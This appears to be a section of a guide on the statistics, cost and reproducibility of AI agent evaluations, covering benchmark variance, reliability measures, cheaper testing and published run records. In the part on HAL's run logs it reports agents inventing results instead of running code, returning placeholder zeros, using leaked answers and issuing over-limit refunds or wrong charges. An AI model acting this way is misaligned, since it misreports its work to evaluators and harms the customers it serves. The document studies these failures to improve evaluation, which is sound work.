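Between-task variance arises because some tasks are easier for the model than others, so the score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Within-task variance arises because the model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of variance, but rerunning the same tasks reduces only within-task variance because it doesn't show how the model would perform on other tasks.

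When every task is pass or fail and the evaluator runs the benchmark once, the formula reduces to:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks the model passed. With 50 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 36% to 64%.

Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If both score around 50% on 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 7.07 points. If the evaluator has only the overall scores, the standard error of the difference is √(7.07² + 7.07²), or 10 points. The scores must then differ by about 20 points (1.96 × 10) before she can rule out chance at the 95% level. A true difference of 20 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below 20 points about as often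 as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference would have to be about 28 points.

Public leaderboards contain much smaller gaps. On a software repair benchmark with 50 tasks, HAL lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 72% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 68%, a difference of two tasks. By the same calculation, the two scores would need to be about 18 points apart to distinguish the difference from chance.

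An evaluator can detect smaller differences between two models by comparing them task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold in the 50-task example falls from 20 points to 14. Miller calls this a free improvement, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it. The comparison requires each model's result on each task, which a leaderboard with only overall scores does not provide.

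The simple formula can also make a score look too precise. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives.

How far repeated runs help depends on how the difficulty of the tasks varies. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. Applied to small benchmarks, those values give the following errors:

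| Tasks | Runs | Rollouts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |

One run of 100 tasks is as precise as four runs of 50 tasks and takes half as many rollouts. Unlimited runs of the 50 tasks would still leave an error of 4.1 points. Evaluators repeat runs anyway, partly because writing new tasks takes skilled people and partly because they want to know how consistent the model is.

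### How much identical runs differ

On one expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Such differences partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. To measure the remaining variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), ran every combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts.

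Across ten identical runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, and a single lucky run could produce a gain that large.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among likely tokens. At zero it should always choose the most likely one, making every run the same, but the scores varied about as much as before. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, and this can occasionally change which token is most likely. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. Two rollouts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then worded the next sentence differently. One then searched a single file and the other a whole folder, and only the one that searched the folder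 solved the task.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because it changes the system under test. A model that answers a question correctly 51% of the time at normal temperature may always get it right at temperature zero, and a model that answers it correctly 49% of the time may always get it wrong. In Miller's example, lowering the temperature to zero removes the within-task variance but triples the between-task variance, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Temperature also affected performance in the coding experiment, where one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

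Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the 95% confidence level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 10-point improvement takes one run of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes about 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks. One of the agents scored 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error formula implies that the choice of tasks adds about another 1.5 points of uncertainty, however often the evaluator repeats the test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead uses 52 runs of a single coding task for each pairing it studies. This measures consistency on that task in detail but provides little evidence about others. Variation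 also depends on the model. The agents in the 60,000 rollouts solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and one that solves nearly all of them has less room to vary.

### Success on every attempt

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt, and a company that handles thousands of such requests needs nearly all of them to go well. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A larger k can lower pass^k but never raise it, and the reverse is true of pass@k.

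To estimate pass^k for a task, an evaluator calculates the share of all possible groups of k rollouts in which every rollout succeeded. If an agent succeeded in 6 of 8 rollouts, 20 of the 56 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 3 is 36%. For k = 8, the evaluator needs at least eight rollouts of every task.

A widely repeated figure is that agents' success rate falls from 60% on one run to 25% over eight. Hugging Face quotes it and credits τ-bench and Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). *Beyond Accuracy* also took it from τ-bench but called the measure pass@8, which usually counts a task as solved if any of eight runs succeeds, and so could not be lower than the single-run score. In the τ-bench experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61.2% of 115 retail tasks on average, and its pass^8, the share of tasks solved in all eight runs, was below 25%. The figure therefore describes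 one model from 2024 on one set of tasks. Mehta's own tests of six agents found a smaller fall, from 68–74% on one run to 52–73% over eight.

The 25% is as high as it is because tasks differ in difficulty, and the easy ones account for nearly all the perfect records. If an agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, its chance of eight successes in a row would be only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Suppose instead that it always solves a quarter of the tasks and has a 47% chance on each of the others. Its average is still 60%, but the easy quarter contributes 25 points to pass^8 and the rest contribute about 0.2. When Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, success rates varied widely across the tasks. An agent whose score falls from 60% to 25% may therefore be dependable on some kinds of request and erratic on others, which is useful to know before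 putting it to work.

The coding experiment shows the same pattern in newer models. Over five attempts, the agent that averaged 34.4% solved 15.5% of tasks every time and 52.9% at least once. A stronger agent that averaged 63.5% solved 49.1% every time and 76.2% at least once.

### Reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents are becoming more reliable as they become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the API allowed it. This took 955 rollouts per model, before the further tests.

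The team then reworded each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. It also made tools fail on about 20% of calls and changed the format of dates and data. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and it used GPT-4o to look for violations such as an unauthorized cancellation. The team calculated twelve measures from the results, in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

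For each task, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. With five attempts, five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the error.

Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when the request was reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They also broke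 fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, so comparing consistency with accuracy needs care. In the tracker's table, the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. A model that improves from always failing a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent, although most users would prefer the improved model. This is part of why outcome consistency has grown slowly. It does not explain the poor performance on reworded requests, which the team measured as a loss of accuracy.

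Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. Each might solve 90% of tasks, while one always fails on the same 10% and the other fails at random. A company could send the first agent's weak cases to a person, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. One objection to measuring reliability is that a sufficiently accurate model would be reliable too. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point.

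The study has limits that more money could reduce. The team used one scaffold for each benchmark, and 26 tasks are too few to tell similar models apart. The newest models in the study date from the spring of 2026, before Claude Fable 5.

### A yearly budget

An evaluator can estimate the cost of a year's testing by multiplying five numbers:

yearly cost = models × settings × benchmarks × repeats × cost per run

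Hugging Face counts 81 combinations of model and benchmark in HAL's $40,000 sweep, each run once, for an average of about $494 per run. It estimates that running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000. Running PaperBench eight times would raise the cost of testing one agent from $9,500 to $76,000.

Now suppose a group tests one new model a month, at two effort settings, on nine benchmarks. It needs 12 × 2 × 9 = 216 combinations. The total depends heavily on the cost per run:

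| Cost per run | Basis | One run each | Eight runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $190 | A separate sweep of 242 agent runs for $46,000 | $41,000 | $328,000 |
| $494 | HAL's average | $107,000 | $854,000 |
| $994 | Claude Fable 5 on ten benchmarks in June 2026, for $9,940 | $215,000 | $1.7 million |

The highest row uses the cost of a leading model for every model, so it is an upper estimate for a group that also tests cheaper ones. The lowest row comes to $328,000 with eight repeats, and no row includes salaries or the cost of writing tasks.

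Eight runs are not always worth the cost. In the 50-task example, going from four runs to eight doubles the cost but reduces the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.6 points. If the group wants an average score, it could stop at three or four runs and spend the rest of the money on more tasks. If it wants to know how often an agent succeeds eight times in a row, it needs all eight. It could also run every combination once and repeat only those with close results, or use fewer tasks in each run.

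The budget should leave room for unplanned repeats. If someone corrects one of the nine benchmarks at the end of the year, rerunning all 12 models on it eight times at each setting would cost another $95,000 at HAL's average price. Any model that its developer had withdrawn by then would drop out of the comparison.

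## Ways to make evaluation cheaper

An evaluator can save money by running fewer tasks, cutting attempts short, paying less for tokens and grading, or testing a narrower skill. Each method loses some information, so the right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Running fewer tasks saves the most, and researchers first worked out how to do it on simple question-and-answer benchmarks.

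### Spending less on weak models

HELM, a broad benchmark that Stanford University released in 2022, tested each model on about 65,000 examples in 16 subject areas, which could cost more than $10,000 per model. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that the ranking hardly changed with a tenth of the examples in each area. With 400 times fewer examples, models still fell into the same small groups. Dropping whole subject areas was much riskier, because the choice of areas could easily change which model came first. To save money on a test like this, an evaluator should ask fewer questions on each subject but keep all the subjects.

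The team then designed Flash-HELM, which uses little computation on weak models because their exact rank rarely matters. The evaluator starts with a sample size of 20 and works out the new model's rank and how far off that rank could be. Suppose the model comes 30th and the error is at most six places. Its true rank is then no better than 24th, which puts it in the bottom tier (20th and below), and testing stops. A better model goes on to samples of 50, 200 and 1,000, and only a contender for first place takes the full test. On seven models not used to design the method, it cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and gave ranks close to the originals.

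Flash-HELM is useful for screening many models, but it saves the least on the strongest ones, which safety evaluators most often need to test. Even the full HELM could not reliably rank adjacent models, which often swapped places when the examples changed.

### Estimating 14,000 answers from 100

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated a model's score on the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU from its answers to 100. They used item response theory, the statistical method behind exams such as the SAT. A common form of it gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as:

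P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher and a is 1. Polo and colleagues used a version in which a model has several abilities.

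They collected public results for 395 models and used three quarters of them to estimate the values for every question. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar values and took one question from each. Each chosen question is weighted by the size of its cluster, so a question from a cluster of 280 out of 14,000 counts for 2% of the score. A new model answers the 100 questions, and its answers are used to estimate its abilities. From these, the formula predicts the model's chance of success on each question it did not answer, and the final estimate combines these predictions with the weighted score. The estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by at most 4 points for almost every model.

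The method assumes that questions that were hard for earlier models are also hard for new ones. Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in ability could break this assumption. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found that, for new models that differed from the earlier ones, a plain random sample beat all but one of the more elaborate methods. But one random sample can be much less accurate than another, as *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) explains. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and concluded that no reduction is safe for every benchmark.

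A developer who wants a quick check on a model in training can accept an error of 2 points, but that is too large for ranking today's leading models on MMLU, where scores differ by only a few points.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. In item response theory, the information a question provides about a model's ability is a² × p × (1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. For the same discrimination, a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of getting right.

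In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the values of each question from the results of 102 models. Their software gives a new model the most informative question, updates the estimate of its ability and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of questions. On MMLU, this method used a fiftieth as many questions as random sampling, but its results were steadier and better predicted how models would rank on another test of similar skills. They tested it on six open models at many points during training, so the evidence is weaker for finished models at the frontier.

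The gains were smaller on a working product. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data analysis agent at Meta, whose main benchmark had 519 questions and took about three hours to run. They calibrated their methods on 287 earlier runs and tested them on 287 later ones. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.79 points for random sampling, 1.40 for a fixed set spread across levels of difficulty, and 1.03 for the best adaptive method. They deployed a fixed set because it was simpler to operate.

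Adaptive testing also takes longer, because the next question can't be chosen until the model has answered the previous one. Different models also answer different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce, as Ling and colleagues point out. An independent evaluator has even more reason than Meta to prefer a fixed set of questions, because outsiders should be able to check its results.

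A buyer who only wants to pick the best agent can save more with successive halving, which means running all the candidates on a few tasks, dropping the weaker half, and spending more on the rest. On SWE-bench, this method reached the target set in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent in full. It does not give precise scores for the agents it drops, and it saves little when the leading candidates have similar scores.

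### Why agent tests shrink less

Agent benchmarks often have only 50 to 300 tasks, so an evaluator cannot remove many before the result depends mostly on chance. Each remaining task needs a long rollout. There are also fewer earlier results to learn from, and they are a poorer guide to how a new agent will perform because the scaffold affects performance too.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposed keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction (Hugging Face gives the range as 2- to 3.5-fold). The estimated saving per agent ranged from about $10 on the τ-bench airline tasks to $189 on Online Mind2Web, and totaled $447 out of roughly $720 across the six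 benchmarks with cost data.

The filter preserves rankings better than scores, so it suits a leaderboard that publishes ranks. When Ndzomga tested agents whose scaffolds had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But they explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% in an easier test where the tasks could be chosen using other agents with the same scaffold.

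To identify the tasks of medium difficulty, an evaluator must first run five to ten agents on the whole benchmark, or about 15 for stable results. A large jump in agents' ability can make those tasks easy, and the evaluator then has to run the full benchmark again. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks fell within the medium range.

Evaluators who need a score can estimate it by running a subset of a benchmark's tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks by features such as type, source and length, then took one from each group in turn. This method needs no results from earlier agents. Running GPT 5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated score was off by 0.8 points. Across 13 agents, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling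 and 12.6 for choosing the tasks with pass rates closest to 50%. The method was less accurate on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, where a fifth of the benchmark is only ten tasks. The median error there was 13 points, slightly worse than random sampling.

### Shorter attempts, spending caps and batches

An evaluator can also save money by stopping a run once its outcome is predictable. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made its only change to a program, the correct one, at step 23 of 45 and spent the remaining steps on further tests. The team trained two small classifiers on past rollouts, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either is confident enough, the software stops the agent and records the predicted outcome.

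On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping removed 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 points. Running the benchmark once cost between $715 and $935 with three leading models in June 2026, so the saving is worthwhile for a team that tests repeatedly during development. Early stopping is poorly suited to safety testing. If an agent repairs a program at step 23 and would have deleted a user's files at step 40, a test that stops after the repair records a success and misses the deletion.

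A spending cap makes the cost of an evaluation predictable. ResearchGym allows $10 of API use per task, so its 15 attempts cost at most $150 in tokens. A cap in dollars favors cheaper models, since $10 buys 200,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.1 but 25 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. It is therefore more useful to a buyer with a fixed budget than to someone testing for dangerous abilities.

Some developers charge less for batches of requests that can wait. Batches suit benchmarks of separate questions, because the evaluator can send all the questions at once. They are less practical for agents, because each step depends on the previous reply. If each batch took an hour, a 50-step task would take about two days. Adaptive testing has the same problem, so an evaluator may have to choose between asking fewer questions and paying less for each one. Cached-token pricing helps agents most.

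### Cheaper judges and narrower tests

A cheaper judge model lowers the cost of grading but may make more mistakes. Ling and colleagues describe methods that use a small number of human grades to correct the judge's scores. Suppose a cheap judge passes 80% of 1,000 replies. People then grade a random sample of 100 and pass 76, where the judge passed 82. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 74%.

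The correction is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.8 points if the judge and the people disagreed on eight of the 100 replies. The evaluator should also check a sample of each model's replies, because a judge that scores one model too high and another too low can change their order. Other methods use the cheap judge for clear cases and a stronger judge for doubtful ones. Both approaches save the most when grading is a large part of the total cost, since the model being tested still has to produce every reply.

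An evaluator can also leave out part of a test. PaperBench Code-Dev, a version of the paper replication test that skips running the agent's code, halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper. The total cost of the test falls from about $9,500 to $4,200. The result is useful for comparing how well agents write research code, but not for finding out whether they can replicate research.

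### Why a good ranking can miss rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 500 attempts lowers an agent's score by 0.2 points. That will rarely change a ranking, but the failure could matter a great deal if the agent handles payments. An evaluator needs many trials to find such failures or to show that they are very rare.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

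(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and doctors use it for side effects that have not yet appeared in a trial. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula, with an adjustable confidence level, to software that learns by trial and error. The table uses $1.84 per rollout, the average cost on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost | Chance of missing a 1-in-500 failure |
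|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $184 | 82% |
| 300 | 1% | $552 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $1,840 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $5,520 | 0.2% |

Cutting the number of trials from 3,000 to 100 saves more than $5,000, but the evaluator can then rule out only failure rates above 3%, rather than above 0.1%. For a product that handles a million requests a day, this raises the upper bound from 1,000 failures a day to 30,000.

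Ordinary benchmarks are large enough for some safety claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful reply are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful replies with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. Much rarer failures can still matter because deployed models answer billions of queries a day, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes.

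The rule also requires the trials to be a random sample of the situations the evaluator cares about, so 100 runs of the same 30 tasks do not count as 3,000 trials. Ndzomga's filter does not meet this requirement because it removes every task that more than 70% of earlier agents passed. An evaluator using it would miss an unexpected failure on an easy task. When Asgari and colleagues chose the tasks with pass rates closest to 50%, they found fewer failures than with random sampling on eight of ten benchmarks.

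An evaluator who wants to find failures for the developer to fix can search for them directly. Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to judge which tasks in SWE-bench Verified were hardest. Agents failed 53% of the tasks chosen this way, compared with 27% of a random sample. Maji and Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, also considered how much harm a failure would do, so they gave payments priority over simple lookups. In a replay of 824 recorded trials, their method used 50 trials to find 86% of the failures, weighted by harm, that a search with perfect knowledge could have found. Spreading the 50 trials evenly found 25%.

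A targeted search cannot show how common failures are, and if it finds none, the 3/N bound does not apply. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small share of inputs causes most failures, and that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can have very different failure rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tries to avoid huge samples by extrapolating, for example from 1,000 test queries to the worst case among 100,000 real ones. Its forecasts can change with the choice of test queries, so they can serve as warnings but are weaker evidence that a model is safe.

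## Publishing code, data and run records

Readers can check a published score only with the material the evaluator has released, and a percentage alone is not enough. With the right files, an outsider can redo the arithmetic, regrade the answers, repeat the test, or argue that it measures the wrong thing. Redoing the arithmetic takes only a spreadsheet, but repeating a test of agents means paying for every token again.

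### What each file lets others check

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about voting and reports a score of 85%. If she also publishes whether the model passed each question, readers can count the 170 passes, calculate the margin of error and compare two models question by question. If she adds the model's replies, the correct answers and her scoring rule, readers can regrade the replies. They might find that the judge model failed six replies for giving the right deadline in an unusual date format, and could then correct the score to 88% without querying the model again.

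To repeat the test, the reader also needs the prompts, harness, scaffold, settings and exact model version. Even with all of these, the score may differ by chance, so repeating the test is a poor way to catch a grading mistake. An election expert who has only the questions and answers can still object to the test's design, for example because most questions are about registration and few are about polling places.

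| Published material | Check it allows | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each task, analysis code | Recomputing the result | Almost nothing |
| Replies, correct answers, scoring rule | Rescoring the replies | Staff time or a judge model |
| Tasks, prompts, harness, scaffold, settings, model version | Rerunning the test | About as much as the first run |
| Tasks, correct answers, scoring rule | Challenging the design | Expert time |
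| Token counts and prices | Comparing value for money, budgeting for a repeat | Almost nothing |

Without such details, two accurately reported scores can appear to contradict each other. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. Scores can also differ because the same named measure was calculated in different ways. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. On one standard text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if N is the number of tokens and 8.79 if N is the number of words, although its predictions are identical.

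### ProPublica's release of the COMPAS data

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica tested COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the program's predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. The program was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but it wrongly labeled black defendants as likely to reoffend at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

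ProPublica released its analysis code and a database of criminal histories, jail and prison time, demographics and COMPAS scores, so anyone could recompute its results. *Predicting Crime*, a case study for students, recomputes them from a file with one row for each of 7,214 defendants.

Barenstein (2019) also used the released data to find a mistake, described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. To measure reoffending over two years, ProPublica should have left out everyone scored after April 1, 2014, because less than two years had passed by the time it collected the data. It left out only those who had not reoffended. Barenstein noticed this by plotting the number of defendants by COMPAS screening date, which showed that the data included people screened after the cutoff.

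The file therefore contained too many reoffenders, which inflated the overall reoffending rate and the share of high-risk defendants who were later arrested. The mistake did not affect ProPublica's finding that false alarms were twice as common for black defendants, because the rate of false alarms depends only on defendants who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly.

Other critics challenged the method. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public justice-system data to infer parts of the COMPAS formula, and contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about the program. ProPublica had assumed that the score changes linearly with age. Without that assumption, the score does not necessarily depend on race. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so neither side could inspect it directly. An evaluator who publishes everything she has lets others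 check her work, but they may still be unable to inspect the system she tested.

### What HAL's run records revealed

Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all 21,730 HAL agent rollouts, about 2.5 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 60 years to read them. The team instead used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches the logs for behavior that researchers describe. They applied it to 2,184 rollouts from four benchmarks and checked samples of the flagged cases by hand, finding that between 87% and 100% were correct. They did not measure how many cases the tool missed, so some behavior may be more common than the reported counts.

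The team found the leaked test examples in its customer service scaffold by searching the logs; the final scores would not have revealed them. In December 2025, it removed the affected runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, which had cost about $1,000, and posted a correction on its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official code, so any other group that used it had the same problem.

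On AssistantBench, which tests research on the web, agents came across the correct answer in eight cases, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. They did not always use it, and in one case Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the dataset but kept searching elsewhere. Agents on CORE-Bench sometimes invented results instead of running a paper's code. One could not run a simulation, so it guessed which of two methods would use more energy. On SciCode, an agent that had to calculate a grid of numbers returned a grid of zeros.

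The logs also contained costly mistakes that don't show up in a pass or fail mark. One customer service agent refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Both agents used the scaffold with the leaked examples, so these cases don't show how often a properly tested agent would make such mistakes.

Some failures had little to do with the model's ability. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package in 40% to 56% of failed tasks. These obstacles did not always cause the failure, since agents on SciCode also ran into one in 28% of the tasks where they made some progress. On AssistantBench, agents got conflicting instructions for when they were unsure. The task required them to leave the answer blank, while the scaffold required them to use a separate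 setting. Some agents explained why they could not answer, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

Outsiders have also improved HAL's results by changing the test setup. According to the project's *Insights* page, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini told the team about an updated scaffold after it published a CORE-Bench result for Claude Opus 4.5. The model scored 42.2% for $169 with HAL's own scaffold and 77.8% for $87 with Claude Code. But the same switch lowered the older Opus 4.1's score from 51.1% to 42.2%, so a single score from either scaffold would have misrepresented one of the two models.

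### An agent that passed by doing nothing

Some faults are visible in a benchmark's tasks and grading code, without run records. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench's airline tasks, some of which are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent will look up the rules and refuse. The grading also passed an agent that returned only empty replies. This agent passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

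Hugging Face attributes this finding to the HAL paper, but Zhu's team made it by studying how the benchmark works. It changes how to read HAL's own leaderboard, where 13 of the 26 airline entries score below 38%, including agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. HAL has since published a version of the test without the 24 faulty tasks. According to its *Benchmark* page, some answer keys had required agents to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and some tasks asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

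Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. The team chose only benchmarks with open code, so the study provides no evidence on whether closed ones are better.

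### What Inspect and other harnesses record

Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, saves a log of each run. According to Batzner and colleagues, the log lists the task, dataset, model, software versions, generation settings, scaffold steps and start time. It can also list the tools available to an agent, the limits on its work, the setup of its isolated computer, and the judge model and its instructions. For each task, it stores the messages, tool calls, score, token use, timing and any errors.

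With a full Inspect log, a reader can recompute the result and rescore the replies. To rerun the test, the reader also needs the evaluator to share the files on the isolated computer, because the log only describes that computer. HELM's software spreads similar information over several files, and the LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used program, saves individual replies only if the evaluator turns on that option. A researcher who wants to combine results from all three must first convert them to one format.

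### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for this purpose, with a public repository of results. About 150 researchers gave feedback on its design. The project provides software that converts logs from Inspect, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, and contributors have written converters for many leaderboards. Each record covers one run and has five parts:

| Part | Main fields |
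|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the result comes from a direct run or from a paper or leaderboard |
| Model | Developer, model name, and the API provider or local software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum output, prompt template, tools and limits |
| Results | Benchmark, dataset, measure, whether a lower score is better, score and margin of error |
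| Individual tasks (optional) | Prompt, correct answer, reply or full conversation, score, token use, timing and errors |

The format requires only a few fields, so contributors can add old results even when some details are missing. If two evaluators report different scores for the same model, the repository keeps both. To correct an accepted record, a contributor adds a new record and links it to the original. The original stays available and unedited because other researchers may have used it.

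By May 2026, the repository had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the 31 source formats. Every entry included the model's name, and 96% linked to the benchmark. Only 30% included the number of samples behind the margin of error, 27% named the provider or platform that ran the model, and 23% included the temperature.

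When every result is counted equally, about 99% did not identify the platform. That figure depends heavily on one source, since 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers. Some of the missing details may be in the papers, but readers cannot easily compare the results if they have to search thousands of papers for those details.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and sorted the information a good report needs into five stages: design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. Evaluators rarely publish some of this information, such as the decisions they made during a trial run, so the cards use a shorter list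 of 28 fields that evaluators are likely to publish.

Each score on a card has a path that shows exactly what it measures. The claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", for example, leads to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on a set called MATH-500. The card then gives four kinds of information:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the basic settings for a rerun are available. For all models these are the temperature and maximum output, and for agents also the harness, the plan of steps and the limits.
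- **Completeness:** how many of the 28 fields have been filled in.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.
- **Comparability:** whether scores differ by more than 5% between test setups or between organizations.

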